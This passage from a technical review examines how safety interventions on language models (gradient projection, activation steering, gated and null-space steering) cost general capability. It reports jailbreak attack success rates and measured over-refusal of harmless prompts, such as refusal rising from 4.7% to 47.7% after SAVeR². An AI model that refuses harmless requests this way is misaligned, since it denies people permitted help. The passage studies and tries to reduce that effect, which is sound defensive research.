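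OGPSA and SAVeR² differ when the safety gradient also helps general ability or reasoning. In the two-weight example, suppose the gradient for general ability or reasoning is (10, 0). If the safety gradient is (−3, 4), both methods change it to (0, 4). If it is (3, 4), OGPSA still changes it to (0, 4), while SAVeR² leaves it alone.

SAVeR² protects reasoning but not safety. In the original example, adding the reasoning gradient to (0, 4) gives (10, 4), and a step of 0.01 raises the safety loss by 0.14, compared with only 0.05 under ordinary training. To limit this, SAVeR² picks the reasoning examples that conflict least with safety.

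On a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, SAVeR² raised the score on one test of jailbreak resistance from 53.2% to 98.4%. The average score for mathematics, coding and knowledge fell only from 65.5% to 64.8%. Accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, fell further, from 39.8% to 33.7%, although Sun and colleagues describe the method as "effectively eliminating the safety tax". Those percentages are consistent with a test of 166 problems, which would mean the model solved about ten fewer. In the 14-billion-parameter version, coding scores rose slightly, but the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 3 points.

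Projection may account for only a small part of the preserved ability. Without the conflict-reducing steps, the seven-billion-parameter model scored 90.6% instead of 93.1% on 500 mathematics problems and solved about two fewer programming problems. Differences this small could be due to chance. When the reasoning problems were removed from training, the model solved about six fewer programming problems.

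### Limits of first-order protection

Both methods rely on a *first-order* approximation, which treats the loss as a straight slope over each step. For a change Δ in the weights, the loss on the protected task actually changes by about

g·Δ + ½ΔᵀHΔ

where H measures the curvature. Projection removes the harm in the first term but leaves the second. This remainder is small for one step, but it can add up. If curvature adds 0.0001 to the loss at each step, 1,000 steps add 0.1.

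The guarantee for SAVeR² makes the limit explicit. If no step harms reasoning to first order, then

total loss of reasoning ability ≤ (L/2) × sum of (step length)²

where L is the greatest curvature along the way. Halving the length of each step and taking twice as many would halve this bound. But nobody knows L for a large model, so the formula cannot show whether the loss will be half a point or ten. It also concerns average performance on problems like those used in training, which may explain how a coding benchmark could fall anyway.

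The reference gradients also go out of date. In a test with only the second stage of training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.57% on SimpleQA without OGPSA and 3.35% when OGPSA recomputed the gradients every five steps. When OGPSA computed them only once, the score was 1.50%, no better than without it.

Neither method protects an ability that its reference examples leave out. When OGPSA used only the helpfulness examples, the SimpleQA score rose to 1.94%, compared with 3.17% when it used only the truthfulness examples. Over-refusal is a particular risk when the reference examples are mathematics and coding problems, because these rarely resemble harmful requests. After SAVeR², the seven-billion-parameter model refused an average of 47.7% of harmless prompts across three tests, up from 4.7%. Adding alarming but harmless prompts to the training data reduced this to 22.3%, which was still nearly five times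 the original rate.

It is also unclear how much better projection is than mixing in the right data. Sun and colleagues compared OGPSA with adding 10,000 general examples to safety training. In the two-stage test on Qwen, adding the examples preserved SimpleQA performance but lowered the StrongReject safety score from 95.5 to 73.2. They tried only one mixture, though, and a smaller share of general data might have kept more of the safety gain. Since minimising a plain sum of losses has matched more complex optimisers elsewhere, a fair test would try several mixtures and give each method the same compute.

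## Predicting the size and shape of the capability tax

OGPSA and SAVeR² check whether a change to the weights would hurt tasks the model should still do well. Engineers can run much the same check on steering, because adding a constant vector to the activations is equivalent to changing one set of the network's weights. The argument below uses that equivalence to apply results from multi-task learning to steering. It is an inference, not a published result, and some of its predictions have not been tested directly.

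### Steering as a change of bias

A layer finishes by multiplying the MLP's hidden values z by a weight matrix W and adding a fixed list of numbers b, called a *bias*. The result goes into the residual stream:

h₂ = h₁ + Wz + b

If steering then adds αv, the activation becomes

h₂' = h₁ + Wz + (b + αv)

Adding the same steering vector αv to a layer's output at every token is equivalent to changing the layer's bias from b to b + αv. Xu and colleagues point out this equivalence and use it to treat steering and fine-tuning as versions of one operation.

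Multi-task researchers compare tasks by their gradients with respect to shared weights, and a bias is a shared weight. Let gₖ be the gradient of task k's loss with respect to b. One backward pass per example is enough to compute it: add up the gradients with respect to the activations of all the tokens, then average over the task's examples. For a push of strength α along v,

change in task k's loss ≈ α gₖ·v + ½α² vᵀHₖv

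where Hₖ measures the curvature of the loss. The slope gₖ·v shows whether the task conflicts with the steering. If it is positive, a small push hurts the task, and if it is negative, a small push helps. The curvature term has the same sign whichever way the push goes.

### Gains and losses that cancel

Suppose that training minimised a weighted sum of the task losses, with weights pₖ that add up to 1. At the minimum, no small change to the bias can lower the sum any further, so the weighted average of the gradients is zero. The weighted slopes must then cancel too, whatever the direction v:

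p₁(g₁·v) + p₂(g₂·v) + … ≈ 0

When averaged across tasks, gains and losses cancel, leaving only the effect of curvature, which grows with α². The table shows this calculation for three hypothetical tasks, each with a curvature of 0.01.

| Task | Weight | Slope | Change in loss at α = −1 | At α = 1 | At α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.02 | +0.025 | −0.015 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | +0.01 | −0.005 | +0.015 | +0.12 |
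| C | 0.2 | +0.035 | −0.030 | +0.040 | +0.22 |
| Weighted average | | 0 | +0.005 | +0.005 | +0.08 |

At α = 1, the average loss rises by 0.005, but task C's loss rises by eight times as much. At α = 4, the increase in average loss is sixteen times larger, at 0.08, and task A has lost everything it gained.

Task C can have the steepest slope because it has the smallest weight. A rare task contributes little to the weighted sum, so training can leave it with a steep slope, balanced by a gentle slope on a common task. Abilities that were rare in training should therefore show the largest gains and losses under steering. Testing this would require knowing the proportions of the training data, which developers rarely publish.

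We can also use the cancellation to estimate the capability tax roughly. Suppose that safety was one of the trained tasks, with a weight of 0.05, and that a small push lowers its loss by 0.2. The weighted sum of the other tasks' losses must then rise by 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, and their weighted average by about 0.0105, before any damage from curvature. Strengthening a behaviour that had little weight in training should therefore do little harm to other tasks, at least at first. This is only a guide, because safety training is usually a separate, later stage.

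Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove a version of the cancellation for their simplified, perfectly trained model. In their formula, the curvature is the variance of the changes that the vector makes to the scores of possible next tokens. A push that raised every token's score equally would leave the probabilities, and therefore the loss, unchanged. If two tokens are equally likely and the vector raises one score by α and lowers the other by α, the variance of the changes per unit of α is 1, and a push of α = 0.1 raises the loss by 0.005.

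This argument assumes that training adjusted a bias at the end of the MLP, but Llama and many other recent models have no such bias. The cancellation may still hold approximately, because training could have made the same change through W. If some combination of the hidden values z is close to 1 on every token, a suitable change to W adds about αv each time. The U-shaped curves that Taimeskhanov and colleagues found on web text are evidence that real models are near such a minimum, since otherwise pushing them in one direction would have improved them.

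### Where the argument fails

Projection removes an amount that depends on the activation, so it is not equivalent to a change of bias. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) explains that adding a vector shifts every activation by a constant, while projection is a linear map that engineers must write into the weight matrix, as W − vvᵀW. The gradient with respect to the bias therefore cannot predict the effect of projection. The gradient with respect to W can predict it for small steps, and may cancel across tasks in the same way. But full projection is a large step for a token whose activation lies largely along v.

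The slopes cancel over everything the model was trained on, but they need not cancel when a defence acts on only some inputs, such as the 5% that a classifier like AutoSteer's might flag. All the tasks in that 5% could get worse together. The cancellation also need not apply to ASTRA, whose push varies with the activation and so is neither constant nor always on. Setting an SAE feature to a fixed value comes closer to being both, because the feature is usually inactive on harmless inputs and the change is then the same vector each time.

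The approximation fails for large steps. The loss cannot keep rising with α² forever, and both Xu et al. and Taimeskhanov et al. found that the damage levels off. The formula is unlikely to be useful at α = 50, the value Park et al. chose for ASTRA on LLaVA-OneVision.

The cancellation also covers only the tasks in the training mix, weighted by their training proportions. Loss on a benchmark unlike anything in that mix can have a slope that nothing cancels. A chat model's last stage of training used different data from the first, so the loss on abilities learned only in the first stage may no longer be at a minimum. Benchmark accuracy also doesn't always track loss. A model can become less confident in many right answers without getting any of them wrong, or lose several points because a small change flips answers it was nearly undecided about.

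### Five predictions

| | Prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Size | At modest strength, the average tax is small, but single tasks can lose much more | Supported |
| Mixed signs | Some tasks improve while others get worse | Supported, though nobody has tested whether the weighted effects cancel |
| Strength | For small pushes, the average loss rises with the square of the strength | Supported |
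| Model size | A larger model pays less for the same change in behaviour | Untested |
| Shared inputs | Gradients reveal which tasks conflict more reliably when they come from the same inputs | Untested for steering |

### Evidence on size and mixed signs

Most measurements at modest strength find a small average tax. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), the largest change in accuracy on MMLU and TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, was usually under 5 points. The paper concludes that steering preserves general capabilities, but in two cases the change reached 8.5 and 12.3 points. Several of the other maximum changes were exactly zero, which suggests that the steering barely acted during those tests. Losses were also uneven at the settings in *How Far Can You Steer?*, where arithmetic lost far more than the 3 points that the budget allowed on the protected tests.

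Ong and colleagues provide the fullest data on unintended effects, although they measured behaviours such as concision and initiative rather than capabilities. A separate language model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. Steering one behaviour reliably affected another in 33% to 50% of the pairs tested, so it typically changed 22 to 33 other behaviours. The median reliable effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points across the full range of steering strengths, but the largest effects on Gemma 3 4B exceeded one point. In that model, steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed 9.

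These effects were far from independent, with a single pattern accounting for about 64% of the variation in all three models. The pattern ranged from longer answers with more explanation and initiative to terse ones. Differences in response length alone explained at most 19% of the effects. Because of this pattern, a few well-chosen tests may catch much of what changes in an evaluation. But about half of the reliable effects remained largely unchanged when the pattern was removed from the data, and behaviours related to safety followed different patterns in different model families.

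The evidence that steering raises some scores and lowers others is broad but not very precise. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates activations within a plane and tests the model on shortened benchmarks at every 10 degrees around the full circle. In many cases, the steered model scored higher than the unsteered one. But short benchmarks are noisy, and some scores depended on whether the model formatted its answer correctly. ASTRA's subscores on MM-Vet are also mixed, but they are noisy too.

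Ong and colleagues provide firmer evidence that the signs of these effects are real. Steering raised some behaviours and lowered others, and when they measured all the effects on two separate sets of prompts, the rank correlations between the two sets of results were 0.73 to 0.86. Chance gains would not repeat that consistently. But a change in behaviour is not the same as a change in loss. For example, admitting uncertainty more often could make a model more or less accurate, depending on the question.

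Nobody has checked the stronger claim that gains and losses cancel when weighted by the training mix. Researchers could test this on an open model with published training data. They could compute the slope gₖ·v for each part of the data, check that the weighted slopes add up to about zero, and then steer gently in both directions to see whether the tasks that gain under +v lose under −v.

### Evidence on strength

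*Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) also predicts that capability falls with the square of the steering strength, but for a different reason. It assumes that steering adds random noise to the scores of the likeliest answers. Raising an answer's score by x multiplies its odds by eˣ, and lowering it by x multiplies them by e⁻ˣ. The average of these two multipliers is about 1 + x²/2, which is always more than 1. Noise therefore tends to shift probability towards wrong answers, by an amount that grows with the square of the noise. The intended behaviour changes in proportion to the strength at first, so weak steering improves behaviour more than it reduces capability.

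Their experiments on Llama 2 13B fit the predicted shape. Both the probability of a correct answer on three MMLU subjects and performance on a set of programming problems peaked near zero steering strength and fell on either side. A coefficient of 2.5 was enough to reverse the steered behaviour and reduced accuracy only moderately.

The theory predicts the size of the damage less well. Wolf and colleagues estimated the constant that sets the rate of decline in two ways. Fitting it to the accuracy curves gave 0.33 to 0.66, and measuring the noise directly gave 0.1 to 0.4. The decline depends on the square of the constant, so the midpoints of these ranges imply damage that differs by a factor of about four, though Wolf and colleagues regard the estimates as consistent. Their theorem also gives only an upper limit on accuracy, and the limit is loose for questions the model finds hard. In one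 of their illustrative settings, a question that the unsteered model gets right half the time has a limit of 80% before any steering, so the theorem cannot rule out gains on such questions.

The noise account and the cancellation account differ on which tasks should suffer. If steering only added noise, a small push would not consistently help or harm any task. The results from Ong and colleagues are evidence against noise alone. Random directions changed their behaviour scores by only about 0.007 points, some thirty times less than the median reliable effect of a real steering vector, so real vectors evidently push particular behaviours in particular directions. Noise may still explain part of the damage to tasks unrelated to the steered behaviour.

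The same experiments support the other half of the prediction, that a small push changes performance on a single task in proportion to the push's size. Ong and colleagues fitted a straight line to each behaviour's scores at five steering strengths and found only minor departures from it. They tested only strengths at which the text stayed coherent, so the result provides little evidence about stronger steering.

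Yang and colleagues tested a wider range of methods, 23 in all, on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. In both models, side effects generally grew along with the intended effect as they raised the strength of the intervention. This result doesn't show whether the growth is linear or quadratic.

The loss on ordinary text can test this, because its slope at zero steering could have been nonzero. In the models that Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered, that slope appeared to be zero. KL divergence doesn't help to settle the question, because by the rule in *SteerCheck* it grows with the square of a small push to the activations in any model, well trained or not.

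### Evidence on model size

Research on multi-task learning gives only weak grounds for expecting a smaller capability tax in larger networks. The tax might be smaller because larger networks have room to keep tasks apart, as Caruana's network did with a larger hidden layer, but Standley and colleagues found no consistent advantage for the larger network in their experiments.

Research on steering has mostly measured how model size changes the intended effect. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) reports that the effect shrinks as the model grows, and fits it with the curve

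effect = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x)

If x is the number of parameters in billions, this gives 0.21 for the 7-billion-parameter model, 0.09 for the 13-billion one and 0.08 for the 70-billion one. The curve has three adjustable numbers and the study covered only three models, so a close fit is no evidence that the formula would hold for a fourth. The effect could also be smaller in larger models because their activations have larger norms, so that adding the same vector changes them proportionally less.

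*Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) points the other way. It looked for the smallest push along an SAE feature that raised refusals of harmful requests by 10 percentage points. At layer 20, 12% of the features tested in Gemma 2 2B never produced that increase, compared with 3% in Gemma 2 9B. But layer 20 is about three quarters of the way through the smaller model and only halfway through the larger one, so relative depth may explain the difference.

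Neither result measures the capability tax. If steering's intended effect and its side effects are weaker by the same proportion in a larger model, engineers will steer more strongly and lose just as much capability. *Angular Steering* suggests that smaller models are more prone to interference between features, but offers this only as an untested explanation for its benchmark scores. A direct test would steer several sizes of one model family until refusals rise by the same amount in each, then measure the losses on the same tasks.

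### Evidence on shared inputs

Zhang and Cheng found that the cosine between two tasks' gradients was informative only when the tasks shared enough inputs, and *ForkMerge* found little relation between gradient conflict and harm to performance when the tasks did not. For steering, this means that comparing refusal gradients from typed requests with reading gradients from street signs may mostly reveal how the two sets of inputs differ, rather than whether refusing and reading text conflict in general. A fairer comparison would use one set of images containing written requests, and ask the model both to read the text in each image and to say whether the request is harmful.

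The slope gₖ·v does not have this problem, because v is already fixed. Only the task's own inputs matter, and they should resemble those users will send. So the prediction matters much more for explaining why two abilities conflict than for forecasting what a particular vector will do. No steering study has yet compared gradients from shared and separate inputs.

### Why the angle between directions predicts so little

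Computing gradients takes some work, so a common shortcut is to compare the steering vector with vectors for other behaviours. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj tested this shortcut by steering along one behaviour's vector and measuring the change in another, for every ordered pair of seven behaviours. Tests in four models at seven depths gave 1,176 measurements, all at a relative strength of 0.20.

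The cosine between the two vectors only weakly predicted whether the second behaviour would rise or fall, with a rank correlation of 0.290 (0.214 to 0.372 across the four models). The relationship is probably real. Raj recalculated the correlation for all 5,040 ways of reassigning the behaviour labels, and the reported p-value of 0.0002 is 1 in 5,040, which means that only the true labels produced a correlation that strong.

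The cosine hardly predicted the size of the change. When Raj ignored the signs and compared magnitudes, the correlation was 0.042, indistinguishable from zero. Depth mattered more. Steering one behaviour about 42% of the way through the network changed another by 3.6 percentage points on average, compared with 0.6 to 1.6 points at the other depths. In three of the four models, the layers that gave the best control over the intended behaviour were also close to this depth, so choosing a layer for control alone may lead to large side effects.

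The loss formula suggests why the cosine does so badly. The effect of a small push on behaviour j depends on

gⱼ·v = |gⱼ| × (cosine between gⱼ and v)

The shortcut replaces gⱼ with j's own steering vector and leaves out the length |gⱼ|. A behaviour whose gradient is ten times as long as another's will respond ten times as strongly at the same angle to the steering vector. This agrees with Ong and colleagues' finding that the size of a side effect depends mainly on which behaviour is measured and much less on which one is steered.

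They also found that a steering vector's cosine with the refusal direction did not correlate positively with its measured effect on refusal. So an engineer who wants to make a model friendlier cannot assume that a vector at right angles to the refusal direction will leave refusals unchanged. Their forecasting method predicts the signs better than cosines do, perhaps because it comes closer to measuring gⱼ·v.

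Both studies measured behaviours, so neither shows how well cosines would predict losses in arithmetic or reading. The formula gives no reason to expect cosines to predict those losses any better.

### Predicting the side effects of SAE features

SAE features allow more ambitious predictions, because each dictionary contains thousands of candidate directions and engineers can compute statistics for all of them before steering with any. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) tested whether such statistics predict which features will steer with few side effects. Duan sampled 300 features in each of four models and added each feature's direction, with a coefficient of 1, at the last token of short Wikipedia passages.

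Duan measured two kinds of side effect:

- **Inconsistency.** A feature is consistent if it changes the next-token scores in the same direction whatever the passage. The measure is the average cosine between the change on each passage and the mean change.
- **Spread.** This is the number of features in a later layer that move by more than a threshold.

The predictors came from four groups. The first described the feature's geometry, including how closely its direction resembles those of its nearest neighbours in the dictionary, which Duan calls crowding. The second covered how often and how strongly the feature is active, and the third covered which features tend to be active with it. The fourth covered how strongly the feature's direction would change the next-token scores if it went straight to the output. Duan fitted a linear model to four fifths of the features, used it to make predictions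 for the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every feature had a prediction.

The table gives the rank correlations between predicted and measured side effects, leaving out statistics on how strongly the feature is active.

| Model | Consistency | Spread | Spread, from geometry alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
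| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.54 |

These predictions are much better than those based on how often a feature is active. But the best single predictor of spread was crowding in GPT-2 small and the direct effect on next-token scores in Pythia and Llama. An engineer would therefore have to steer a few hundred features to refit the predictor for each new model and dictionary.

The correlations for spread probably overstate how well the method works. A longer push moves more features past the threshold, so a predictor based only on the length of each direction could also do well. Duan's second experiment is a fairer test, because it divides spread by the size of the effect on the next-token scores. Duan ranked new features by how cleanly they were predicted to steer, then compared the top and bottom groups on new passages. In Llama 3.1 8B, the top group had 26% less spread per unit of effect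 (0.209 against 0.281) but was no more consistent. The top group did better on both measures in GPT-2 small, only on consistency in Pythia, and only on spread in Gemma, by about 4%. Each group had just 25 to 32 features.

Prediction also became less useful with stronger steering, as the loss formula would suggest. In GPT-2 small, the advantage in spread held at coefficients of 0.5 and 1 but weakened at 2. O'Brien and colleagues set their refusal features to values as high as 12. Coefficients aren't directly comparable between models, but forecasts based on weak steering may not hold at the strengths some defences need.

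It is unclear whether steering with a feature from a crowded part of the dictionary does more or less damage overall. Khan and colleagues found that crowded features needed a weaker push to raise refusals, with a rank correlation of up to −0.546 between crowding and the strength required. They suggest that pushing one such feature also activates its neighbours, some of which promote refusal too. In GPT-2 small, Duan found that crowded features disturbed more of the later features at a fixed strength. A crowded feature may therefore need a weaker push but do more damage for a given strength. Khan and colleagues did not measure side effects, and they excluded incoherent replies from their refusal scores, so those scores miss some of the damage.

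Duan also measures changes in later features rather than the capability tax itself. A change in a later feature may not affect whether the model gets a sum right, and could even help. Before relying on these predictions, researchers would need to adjust features that Duan's method ranks as clean and features it ranks as messy until each raises refusals by the same amount, then compare how much accuracy drops on GSM8K and MMLU.

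## Reducing the capability tax

The simplest way to reduce the capability tax is to steer less strongly, but that usually weakens the defence too. Other remedies are meant to keep the protection, and each suits a different cause. A gate helps when steering is applied to inputs that don't need it. Null-space steering helps when the safety vector overlaps with useful information. Training the change into the model avoids altering activations every time someone uses it.

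### Steering only when necessary

A gate estimates how harmful an input is and sets the steering strength to match. If the estimate g runs from 0 to 1, adding a vector becomes h' = h + gαv. For a gate that is either on or off,

tax on a task = (share of its questions that trigger the gate) × (average loss on those questions)

If steering costs 20 points on arithmetic and the gate fires on 5% of arithmetic questions, the tax is about 1 point.

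That share can differ greatly between tasks. Sheng and colleagues tested CAST, an earlier method that adds a refusal vector when the cosine between a prompt's activation and a stored vector crosses a threshold. On three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, CAST cut accuracy to zero on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found that most of the maths prompts fell on the harmful side of the threshold. Yet in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026), CAST left Qwen2.5 7B's MMLU score unchanged at about 74%. The two teams calibrated CAST on different data, but the contrast is still a reason for engineers to count false alarms separately for each task.

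### MoRAS: scaling by estimated risk

MoRAS uses the vision-language model's own inclination to refuse as its estimate of risk. Park and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B paid little attention to dangerous objects in pictures, and that a short written description of the image increased that attention. The method has four steps:

1. The model describes the image briefly. MoRAS adds this description and a safety instruction to the user's question.
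2. The model generates the first three tokens of an answer to the longer prompt. MoRAS computes the cosine S between its next-token probabilities and those of typical refusals, giving earlier tokens more weight.
3. MoRAS converts S into a risk score, r = 1/(1 + e^(−a(S − S₀))), where S₀ is the average similarity on a calibration set and a is a constant.
4. The model answers the original question. For the first three tokens, MoRAS changes the last layer's activation to h' = h + r(μ − h), where μ is the average activation at that position in a refusal.

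At r = 0 the activation is unchanged, and at r = 1 it becomes that of a typical refusal. Values in between can still make the model refuse. Suppose that the right first word of an answer scores 6 points above "Sorry", while in a typical refusal "Sorry" scores 10 points above that word. If we ignore the final rescaling, the right word scores 6(1 − r) − 10r = 6 − 16r points above "Sorry" after blending, so the model starts to refuse once r passes 0.375.

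MoRAS should do little direct damage to reading or arithmetic, because it acts after the last layer and only on three tokens. Its main risk is making the model refuse a harmless question.

The results fit this expectation. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, MoRAS cut the success rate of FigStep attacks from 59.3% to 2.8% without changing any of the five benchmark scores. Scores on GQA and a science quiz were also unchanged on LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen-VL-Chat and InternLM-XComposer. But the MM-Vet total fell from 52.8 to 50.8 on LLaVA-OneVision, from 48.7 to 46.9 on Qwen-VL-Chat and from 50.1 to 49.8 on InternLM-XComposer.

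The loss on LLaVA-OneVision is equivalent to about four of MM-Vet's 218 questions. The model gets roughly half of the questions right, so about eight false refusals would explain the loss. A change this small could also be noise, and counting the refusals would help distinguish the two.

Most of the protection comes from the longer prompt. When Park and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B answer that prompt directly, the attack success rate on SPA-VL fell from 47.2% to 7.1%, but the MM-Vet total also fell, from 30.5 to 28.6. Using the prompt only to estimate risk brought the total back to 30.5, with an attack success rate of 7.6%. This requires more computation because the model must write a description and three trial tokens before it answers.

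### DSAS: a separate strength for each token

A prompt-level gate treats every token alike, even if only one sentence of a long answer is harmful. DSAS sets the strength for each token at each layer, and works with any existing steering method:

h' = (1 − g)h + g × (steered h)

To build the gate, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues ran 32 toxic sentences and 32 neutral ones through the model and averaged each sentence's activations at every layer. They reduced the averages to five dimensions and trained a logistic classifier to separate the two sets. During generation, the classifier estimates the probability of toxicity from each token's activation, and this estimate becomes g.

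The table shows toxicity scores (in %) for text the models generated from test prompts. For each method, the researchers picked the strength that lowered toxicity most while raising perplexity by no more than 5% and lowering MMLU by no more than 3%. They made this choice using the test results, which makes every steering method look better than it is.

| Method | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 7B |
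|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Fixed vector | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| Fixed vector with DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4 | 6.9 | 16.3 |

Here the gate improved safety with a similar loss of capability, but in another test it improved both. Without the gate, steering along a classifier's direction lowered Qwen2.5 1.5B's MMLU score from 60.8% to 57.2%. Adding DSAS and doubling the overall strength raised the score to 59.1%, recovering about half of the lost accuracy, and reduced toxicity from 12.1% to 7.2%. The gate slowed generation by only 2% to 6% compared with ungated steering.

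The gate classified 76% to 80% of new comments correctly, so it still steers some harmless text. When the researchers added heavy noise to the training activations, its output settled near 0.5, which amounts to steering everything at half strength. They regard this as a safe fallback because it is no worse than ordinary steering, but it also steers harmless inputs, which the gate is meant to prevent.

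One remedy is to multiply the steering strength g by max(0, 2A − 1), where A is the classifier's accuracy on examples left out of its training. Steering switches off at 50% accuracy, which is no better than guessing, and keeps 60% of its strength at 80% accuracy. In two experiments, this gave about the same trade-off as choosing an accuracy threshold by hand.

### Null-space steering

A gate still applies the full vector whenever it fires. Null-space steering replaces the fixed vector with a matrix Δ, designed to produce a refusal vector from harmful activations and almost nothing from harmless ones:

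h' = h + λΔh

AlphaSteer, the method of Sheng and colleagues, starts from the requirement that a harmless activation h_b should not change. This means that Δh_b = 0. If the columns of a matrix H_b are activations from a sample of harmless prompts, then

ΔH_b = 0

so every row of Δ must be at right angles to every activation in the sample. To guarantee this, let P be the projection that keeps only directions at right angles to all of them, so that PH_b = 0. Then set Δ = MP. Whatever M is,

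ΔH_b = MPH_b = 0

The harmless activations now lie in the null space of Δ, and M is free to produce refusals. AlphaSteer chooses the M that minimises

|MPH_m − R|² + c|MP|²

where the columns of H_m are activations from harmful prompts, every column of R is the refusal vector, and c penalises large matrices. The problem has an exact solution, so the method needs no gradient training. On Llama 3.1 8B the fitting took 90 seconds.

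A three-dimensional example shows how this protects a signal that the refusal vector overlaps. The first number of each activation represents written text, and the refusal vector is (−3, 0, 4), so adding it weakens the text signal. The harmless sample contains activations for a street sign, (5, 0, 0), and a labelled diagram, (3, 4, 0). Both have zero as their third number, so P keeps the third number and discards the other two.

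A harmful request has the activation (4, 1, 2). P reduces it to (0, 0, 2), so Δ must turn a third number of 2 into (−3, 0, 4). It does this by multiplying the third number by (−1.5, 0, 2) and ignoring the rest. The results are

Δ(4, 1, 2) = (−3, 0, 4)

Δ(5, 0, 0) = Δ(3, 4, 0) = (0, 0, 0)

The harmful request receives the whole refusal vector, while the sign and the diagram stay unchanged. Adding the vector to everything would have cut the sign's text signal from 5 to 2.

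A chemistry textbook page that was not in the sample has activation (4, 0, 1). The matrix adds (−1.5, 0, 2), which reduces the text signal from 4 to 2.5, a loss of 38%. Adding the page to the sample would protect it, but the three harmless activations would then span the whole space, so P would be zero and the method could no longer steer anything.

### What AlphaSteer saves

The same limit applies to real models. AlphaSteer uses about 14,000 harmless prompts, while Llama's activations have only 4,096 dimensions, so there may be no direction along which all the harmless activations are zero. Sheng and colleagues therefore rank directions by how strongly the harmless activations extend along them, and treat the activations as zero along the weakest 60%. Because they aren't exactly zero there, steering changes harmless activations slightly.

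The table compares AlphaSteer with adding the refusal vector to every prompt. The first column of results is an average over seven jailbreak attacks. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer, which is apparently the unsteered model's own.

| Llama 3.1 8B (all figures in %) | Attacks refused | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | AlpacaEval | MATH | GSM8K |
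|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 49 | 92.4 | 50.0 | 45 | 81 |
| Refusal vector on every prompt | 100 | 4.0 | 10.4 | 37 | 65 |
| AlphaSteer | 92 | 91.2 | 48.1 | 46 | 84 |

The contrast was greater on Qwen2.5 7B, where the fixed vector cut GSM8K accuracy from 96% to 1% and AlphaSteer cut it only to 95%. Each maths test had 100 questions, too few to rule out a loss of several points with AlphaSteer, but the difference between the two methods is far too large to be chance.

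The share of directions that AlphaSteer treats as empty controls the trade-off:

| Share treated as empty | Attacks refused | XSTest answered | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82 | 92.8 | 45 | 81 |
| 60% | 92 | 91.2 | 46 | 84 |
| 90% | 98 | 88.4 | 42 | 78 |
| 99% | 99 | 78.0 | 23 | 33 |

The intervention's strength also needs some margin. The model refused one version of FlipAttack, which disguises a request by reversing its letters, 2% of the time at a strength of λ = 0.4 and 99% of the time at λ = 0.5. Lowering the strength slightly to save a point of accuracy could therefore remove almost all protection against that attack.

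### What the harmless sample leaves out

AlphaSteer protects any weighted sum of the activations in its sample, so it can cover topics that the sample never mentions. When Sheng and colleagues removed all the maths prompts, GSM8K accuracy stayed at 84% on Llama and fell from 95% to 91% on Qwen. They measured how well the sample covers a new activation b by

coverage = |part of b inside the space the sample covers|² / |b|²

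Removing the maths prompts lowered average coverage of maths questions from 0.97 to 0.92. High coverage is a good sign, but it doesn't guarantee that an activation keeps its information. In the three-dimensional example, the chemistry page had a coverage of 16/17, or 0.94, and still lost 38% of its text signal. Δ amplifies the small uncovered part because a harmful activation may also have only a small component outside the harmless space, and Δ must turn that component into a full refusal vector.

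Shrinking the sample of harmless prompts did more damage than leaving out a topic. With 3,000 prompts instead of 14,000, the average of the four capability scores fell from 67.3 to 52.9, close to the loss from a careless choice of method. The share of harmless XSTest prompts that Llama answered fell from 91% to 58%, while GSM8K accuracy fell only from 84% to 78%. XSTest prompts sound alarming, so their activations probably lie closest to those of harmful prompts. Adding more prompts like these to the sample would probably help most.

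The attack results did not show this. With only 1,000 harmless prompts, Llama refused almost every attack because the method had come closer to steering everything.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues ran a harder test, with very little training data. AlphaSteer reduced toxicity less than a fixed vector did on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, and its results relative to DSAS were worst on Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers attribute this to overfitting. For that model, Δ has nearly 13 million entries per layer, whereas the DSAS gate has one weight per dimension. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test whether more data would close the gap. Until someone does, DSAS is the better choice with a few dozen examples, and AlphaSteer is worth considering with thousands.

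### NullSteer and CARE: extending the idea to images

NullSteer, Zhu and colleagues' method, builds the same kind of matrix from harmless image-text pairs. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, it cut the success rate of the strongest altered-image attacks from 53.6% to 10.3%, while ASTRA cut it to 12.4%. The MM-Vet total fell from 32.6 to 31.2 with NullSteer and to 30.6 with ASTRA. On Qwen2-VL, NullSteer barely changed the total, which went from 49.1 to 49.0.

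The 0.65-point gap between the two defences on LLaVA is too small to show that NullSteer preserves more ability. The paper also reports only total scores for MM-Vet, so it doesn't show whether NullSteer protects particular abilities such as reading text.

Scores on MM-Vet and MMBench rose as Zhu and colleagues used more harmless activations, but levelled off at about eight. This is puzzling because eight activations can span at most eight of the model's 5,120 dimensions, far too few to cover everything the benchmarks require. Perhaps eight are enough to remove the large component that nearly all activations share, after which Δ responds only weakly to ordinary inputs. The benchmarks may also be too noisy to reveal further gains. AlphaSteer had losses even with 3,000 prompts, so eight is a poor guide to how many activations a deployed system needs.

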